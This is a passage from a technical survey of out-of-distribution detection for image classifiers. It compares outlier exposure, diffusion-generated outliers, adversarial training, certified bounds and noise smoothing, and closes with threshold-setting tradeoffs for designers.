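Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticised both steps of the argument. The first step is the claim that the generator finds the edge. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this in two dimensions using a classifier already trained on outlier points, which helped the generator find the right places. Vernekar and colleagues trained both the classifier and the generator from scratch on two round clusters. Even after much tuning, the generated points covered only part of the edge and varied little.

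The second step, that low confidence spreads outwards from the training outliers, failed in a test by Vernekar and colleagues. They placed training outliers around both clusters themselves, then tested the classifier on points from a much larger square. Many distant points got high confidence. Training had made the logits nearly equal where the outliers lay, but had not limited how fast they separated further out. If two logits are equal at the outliers and the gap between them grows by 0.2 per unit of distance, then thirty units further out the gap is 6, and the MSP of a two-class classifier is 0.998.

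When the training outliers covered the whole square, the problem disappeared. The criticism therefore applies to outliers that lie close to the known data. The experiments also used simple, low-dimensional data. Bounded pixel values offer little protection, since a logit gap of 6 can occur at a finite distance.

Vernekar and colleagues recommend adding a reject class for the outliers instead of flattening the probabilities. In their experiment, this class also captured the distant points, though they couldn't prove that it always would. Lee and colleagues had tried a reject class and found it worse. Vernekar and colleagues think this may be because the generated images had poor coverage.

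The joint method has also done badly in later comparisons. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The joint method accepts 85% of unknown images, compared with 48% for the plain MSP, and the classifier's accuracy drops from 88% to 80%.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure replaces the generator with a collection of real images. The classifier minimises

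E[−ln p_y(x)] + λ E[U(x′)]

where x is a known image, x′ is an example unknown, U is the uniform loss and λ is its weight. There is no GAN to balance, but the result depends heavily on the collection.

Lee and colleagues tried this too, with CIFAR-10 as the known images and house numbers as the only examples of unknown ones. The detector's acceptance rate fell from 86% to 0.2% for new house numbers, but rose from 86% to 90% for photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small everyday images. House numbers are much alike, so a classifier can learn to reject them without learning anything about other unknown pictures. When house numbers were the known images and CIFAR-10 photographs the unknown examples, the detector rejected almost every unknown image, including those from collections it had not trained on.

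Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, found the same dependence in two defences that had used Tiny ImageNet as example unknowns for CIFAR-10. When they replaced Tiny ImageNet with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise, both defences became notably worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, especially images altered by an attack.

### Outliers from diffusion models

A diffusion model can draw unknown things that resemble the known classes, which saves collecting them. Dream-OOD, the method of Du and colleagues, was an early example and uses the same lever as SD-NAE, the embedding of a single word in the prompt. It has four steps:

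1. Train an image encoder whose output for a picture of a hen lies close to Stable Diffusion's token embedding for "hen".
2. Find training images in sparsely populated parts of this space, measured by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour.
3. Draw random points around each of them and keep the one furthest from the known images.
4. Put that point into the prompt in place of the word "hen" and generate an image.

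Du and colleagues made 1,000 images per class, or 100,000 in all. They then trained the classifier together with a small network that turns the classifier's energy score into a probability that the input is known. That probability replaces the MSP as the detection score, so a tester has to target it instead.

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, keep the first and last stages but choose the points differently. They push the features of every training image in the direction that most increases the classification loss, and count the steps until the predicted label changes. The 5% of images that need the fewest steps lie closest to a boundary between classes. They push the features of these images across the boundary, continue for two more steps and generate a picture from each result.

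The 2025 paper *GOOD* steers the image during denoising instead of changing the embedding. It starts from a prompt for a known class and follows a gradient that either lowers the energy score or increases the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. Its 23,000 images come from many combinations of step sizes, so they range from close to the known class to far from it.

The table gives the share of unknown images accepted at the usual threshold and the accuracy on known images. All the classifiers are ResNet-34s.

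| Method | ImageNet-100, accepted | ImageNet-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, accepted | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 48.1% | 87.6% | 80.2% | 79.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 87.5% | 40.3% | 78.9% |
| BOOD | 35.4% | 87.9% | 10.7% | 78.0% |
| *GOOD*, energy score | 30.8% | 87.2% | – | – |
| *GOOD*, combined score | 17.7% | 87.2% | – | – |

On CIFAR-100, *GOOD* reports a drop from 48.3% to 19.5%, but its starting point isn't the MSP result in the table.

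The two rows for *GOOD* show how much of its lead comes from the score. The combined score mixes energy with feature distance in proportions that depend on how much the whole test set differs from known images. A camera that judges one picture at a time has no test set to compare with known images, so 30.8% is the fairer figure for a deployed detector.

Du and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative to Dream-OOD, using prompts that only named classes outside the known list. On CIFAR-100, the resulting detector accepted 49.9% of unknown images. Three quarters of Dream-OOD's improvement over the MSP therefore came from training on generated unknowns, and the remaining quarter from choosing the embeddings carefully.

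### What these averages leave open

These comparisons use collected photographs that nobody optimised against the detector, so a lower average doesn't show that a search for images that fool it will fail. A detector trained with outlier exposure accepted very few ordinary unknown images but often accepted generated faces.

There is also reason to expect that training on these images will do little to prevent a search from finding false acceptances. *GOOD* starts near a known class and moves towards lower confidence, while BOOD stops just beyond a class boundary, where two classes have similar scores. A search for false acceptances ends where one class scores far above the others. Training on the generated images may lower confidence there too, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

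A developer who wants a classifier to resist this kind of search can run the search during training. In each round, the developer would look for unknown images that the classifier confidently accepts, have people confirm that they are unknown, add them to the example unknowns and retrain. The next search has to target the retrained classifier, since the old images only show where the previous one failed. This may still not be enough, since repeated retraining didn't stop the evolutionary search on handwritten digits.

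The generated images can also be known inputs. *GOOD* describes some of its outliers as close to hens, with distorted combs, feathers and claws. Many people would call such a picture a hen, in which case the detector should accept it. Liao and colleagues observe that pushing a picture too far past the boundary can turn it into another class, possibly a known one.

An ablation in *BOOD* shows that training on generated outliers can badly damage a detector if the outliers are made from the features of known images. Liao and colleagues selected features near the decision boundary but did not push them across it before generating images from them. After training with these images as unknowns, the detector accepted 99.6% of real unknown images, and its AUROC was 0.08 because it had learned to rate known images as less familiar than unknown ones.

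### Training on altered images

Adversarial training does include a search, though only over small pixel changes. At each training step, it looks for the change δ that does the most harm, with no pixel value moving by more than ε, and trains on the altered image. When it covers both kinds of input, the objective is

E[max_δ −ln p_y(x + δ)] + λ E[max_δ U(x′ + δ)]

ALOE uses this form. ATOM alters only the unknown images.

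Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed a third method, ATD, which trains a separate discriminator to decide whether an image is known. A fixed network h, itself trained on altered images, first reduces each image to features. The generator G produces features instead of pictures, because features have fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. The discriminator D maximises

E[ln min_δ D(h(x + δ))] + α E[ln(1 − max_δ D(h(x′ + δ)))] + (1 − α) E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

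The method alters real known images and real example unknowns, but not the generated features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, and that altering its unstable output would harm training.

The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as the known images and changes of up to 8/255 at test time.

| Detector | Altered in training | No change | Known altered | Unknown altered | Both altered |
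|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, MSP | Nothing | 0.879 | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.002 |
| ATOM | Unknown | 0.925 | 0.089 | 0.728 | 0.085 |
| ALOE, MSP | Both | 0.701 | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.127 |
| ATD | Both | 0.877 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.553 |

ATOM and ATD do about equally well when the attack raises the scores of unknown images. When it lowers the scores of known images, ATOM falls to 0.089 and ATD stays at 0.734.

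The tradeoff is that ATD does worse than ATOM on unaltered images. Its AUROC is 0.877, compared with ATOM's 0.925. This means ATD puts 12.3% of known–unknown pairs in the wrong order, while ATOM does so for 7.5%. On CIFAR-10, the shares are 5.7% for ATD and 1.7% for ATOM. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that adversarial training lowers classification accuracy on ordinary images, and that lower accuracy hurts detection. They chose the network h because its training method limits the loss of accuracy.

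### Choosing the outliers to alter

RODEO combines adversarial training with a diffusion model. For each known label, it looks up related words, such as "nail" for "screw", and discards those too close in meaning. It also adds phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw". The diffusion model then changes a known training image towards one of these words or phrases, guided by CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. A second filter removes pictures that still match the known classes. The classifier learns to separate known images from generated ones, with pixel changes applied during training.

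Rejecting a broken screw makes sense in a factory that inspects screws for damage, but it would be a false rejection for a classifier that should recognise screws, because a broken screw is still a screw. Before generating the examples, the developer has to decide which of these jobs the detector should do.

Mirzaei and colleagues claim gains of up to 50 AUROC points over existing methods under attack, with competitive results on unaltered images. They attribute the gains to outliers that are both varied and close to the known data, and support this with a simplified model. Known inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 with variance 1, the unknown inputs in the test lie around a point a, and the training outliers around a′. The best classifier for the training data places its boundary halfway between 0 and a′. If an attacker can move an input by ε, the two error rates are

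false rejection: 1 − Φ(‖a′‖/2 − ε)

false acceptance: 1 − Φ(‖a‖ cos θ − ‖a′‖/2 − ε)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and θ is the angle between a and a′. Take a distance of 4 for the test unknowns, an ε of 0.5 and an angle of zero.

| Distance of training outliers | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 30.9% |

Mirzaei and colleagues prove that once the training outliers are as far away as the test unknowns, moving them further away increases the sum of the two errors. The second and third rows show this increase. The theorem doesn't cover the first row, which shows that outliers can also be too close.

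In this model, all three classifiers rank inputs in the same order and differ only in where they put the boundary. A developer who resets the threshold to pass 95% of known inputs would get the same detector from any of them. Their AUROCs would also be identical, so the theorem can't explain why nearer outliers improve AUROC.

The argument for using varied outliers is stronger. If all the training outliers lie on one side of the known data, a detector with a linear boundary accepts unknown inputs on the other side as known. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because these inputs score as more familiar than the known ones. Training on outliers in every direction produces a closed boundary around the known data.

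### Bounds on confidence near an unknown image

After adversarial training, a stronger search might still succeed. For small pixel changes, interval bounds can rule this out. The method bounds the value of each unit in the network when every pixel can vary freely within ε of its original value. If the inputs to a layer have centres c and half-widths r, and the layer computes Wx + b, then its outputs have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For example, 2x₁ − 3x₂ can move by at most 0.05 if each input moves by at most 0.01. A ReLU replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

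At the last layer, the method computes an upper limit Bₖⱼ for each difference between logits, fₖ − fⱼ. The softmax formula then gives

pₖ ≤ 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Bₖⱼ))

where the sum leaves out class k. With three classes and all the limits equal to 1, no class can exceed 0.58. A detector with a threshold of 0.62 is then certain to reject the image and every altered version within ε. If the limits are 2, the bound is 0.79 and the question stays open, because the ranges are often wider than the values the network can really produce.

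GOOD, the 2020 detector that shares its name with the diffusion method, uses interval bounds of this kind on example unknowns. Each certificate rules out false acceptance for one unknown image, one trained classifier and one limit ε. It does not cover known images. To guarantee against false rejection, a developer would have to compute lower limits on the logit differences separately.

### Smoothing with random noise

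Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, leave the classifier unchanged. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of an image and computes a familiarity score such as the MSP for each. It takes the median m and a measure of spread v, the median distance of the scores from m. The final score is

s = min(S₉₅, m) + max(0, m − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/v)

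where S₉₅ is the value that 95% of known images reach. Above S₉₅, stable scores earn a bonus.

The bonus does not change the decisions of a detector with its threshold at S₉₅, because the final score reaches S₉₅ exactly when the median does. The bonus can still improve the AUROC, and it can change decisions at a higher threshold.

On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, ROSS raised the MSP's AUROC from 0.28 to 0.52 when the attack lowered scores, and from 0.04 to 0.53 when it raised them. Both results are close to chance, which is 0.5. At the usual threshold, the detector still accepted 86% to 90% of unknown images. The attack followed the gradient of the underlying score, so it didn't target the median or the bonus. Adding more noise improved results under attack but worsened them on unaltered images.

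Stoica and colleagues describe ROSS's measured resistance as empirical, but the median score under Gaussian noise can be provably bounded. If an attacker changes the image by a total length of at most r, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the new median must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original noisy scores. When r equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 16th percentile is above the threshold, no such change can cause a false rejection, and if the 84th is below it, none can cause a false acceptance.

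The guarantee covers very little at the noise level Stoica and colleagues chose. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74. With σ at 0.1, that is about 17 standard deviations, so the two percentiles are practically 0 and 100. The guarantee also concerns the median and doesn't carry over to a score with a stability bonus.

### Why the bounds do not reach a new picture

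Both kinds of bound apply only to a neighbourhood of one image. Suppose a developer has a certificate for a photograph of a giraffe with an ε of 8/255. It covers only images in which every pixel is within 8/255 of the same pixel in the photograph. A generated giraffe in another pose differs by far more than that in many pixels, so the certificate does not cover it.

Certifying more photographs doesn't close the gap. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 pixel values, and it takes about 16 neighbourhoods of this size to span the range of each one, so covering every possible image would take about 16³⁰⁷² neighbourhoods, a number with some 3,700 digits. Realistic pictures fill only a tiny part of that space, but nobody has a list of the neighbourhoods they occupy.

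Computing a new bound for each image as it arrives doesn't help with false acceptances either, because the upper bound on confidence around an image can't be lower than the confidence of the image itself. If the detector accepts a generated giraffe with an MSP of 0.9, the bound is at least 0.9. The calculation can show that a rejection is stable, but not that an acceptance is wrong.

Stoica and colleagues leave shifts produced by generative models to future work. Against generated house numbers, GOOD did about as well as chance.

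### Choices for a designer

The first decision is how many false rejections to tolerate to prevent one false acceptance. In an invented example, a system sees 9,900 known images and 100 unknown ones. One threshold rejects 5% of the known images and accepts 40% of the unknown ones, and a stricter one rejects 10% and accepts 20%. The stricter threshold prevents 20 false acceptances but causes 495 more false rejections, so it is better only if a false acceptance does at least about 25 times as much harm as a false rejection. That may be realistic in the hospital, where a doctor looks at every rejected scan, but it's hard to defend in the car that ignores rejected stop signs.

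The choice of training data also depends on which errors matter. A developer worried only about false acceptances can generate unknown images, alter them to raise the classifier's confidence, and then train the classifier to be less confident on them. If false rejections matter too, the training data also needs unusual known images with their correct labels, including images that a search has altered so that the detector rejects them. People should check both sets, because even one mislabelled group, such as the distorted hens, trains the classifier towards the wrong answer.

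Harm can differ by class, which is a reason to set a separate threshold τₖ for each class k. The detector then accepts an image if its top class k has a probability of at least τₖ. Separate thresholds also even out the errors across classes, whereas a single threshold that passes 95% of all known images might pass 99% of one class and 80% of another.

Setting a separate threshold for each class has two drawbacks. An attacker searching for a false acceptance needs only one class to reach its threshold, so lowering the threshold for stop signs to 0.5 makes the search easier. The estimates are also less reliable, because the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, and a threshold that rejects 5% of a class depends on its two or three lowest-scoring images. Sharing a threshold among classes whose errors have similar consequences would give more stable estimates than setting 1,000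 separate thresholds.

Training harder against false acceptances tends to raise false rejections. Azizmalayeri and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional data. When they altered only the unknown points in training, the boundary tightened around the known ones, so a smaller change could get a known input rejected. When they altered both, resistance to false acceptances and resistance to false rejections pulled the boundary in opposite directions. *GOOD* reports a related tradeoff, in which weighting the generated outliers more heavily improved detection but lowered classification accuracy.

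The usual way of setting the threshold can hide an increase in wrongly rejected known images. After each round of training, the developer resets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary known images pass, which always returns the measured false-rejection rate to 5%. The increase appears among unusual known images, such as a blurred stop sign or a drawing of a dog. To measure it, the developer has to keep a separate set of unusual known images, apply the threshold set on ordinary ones, and compare the share rejected before and after training.
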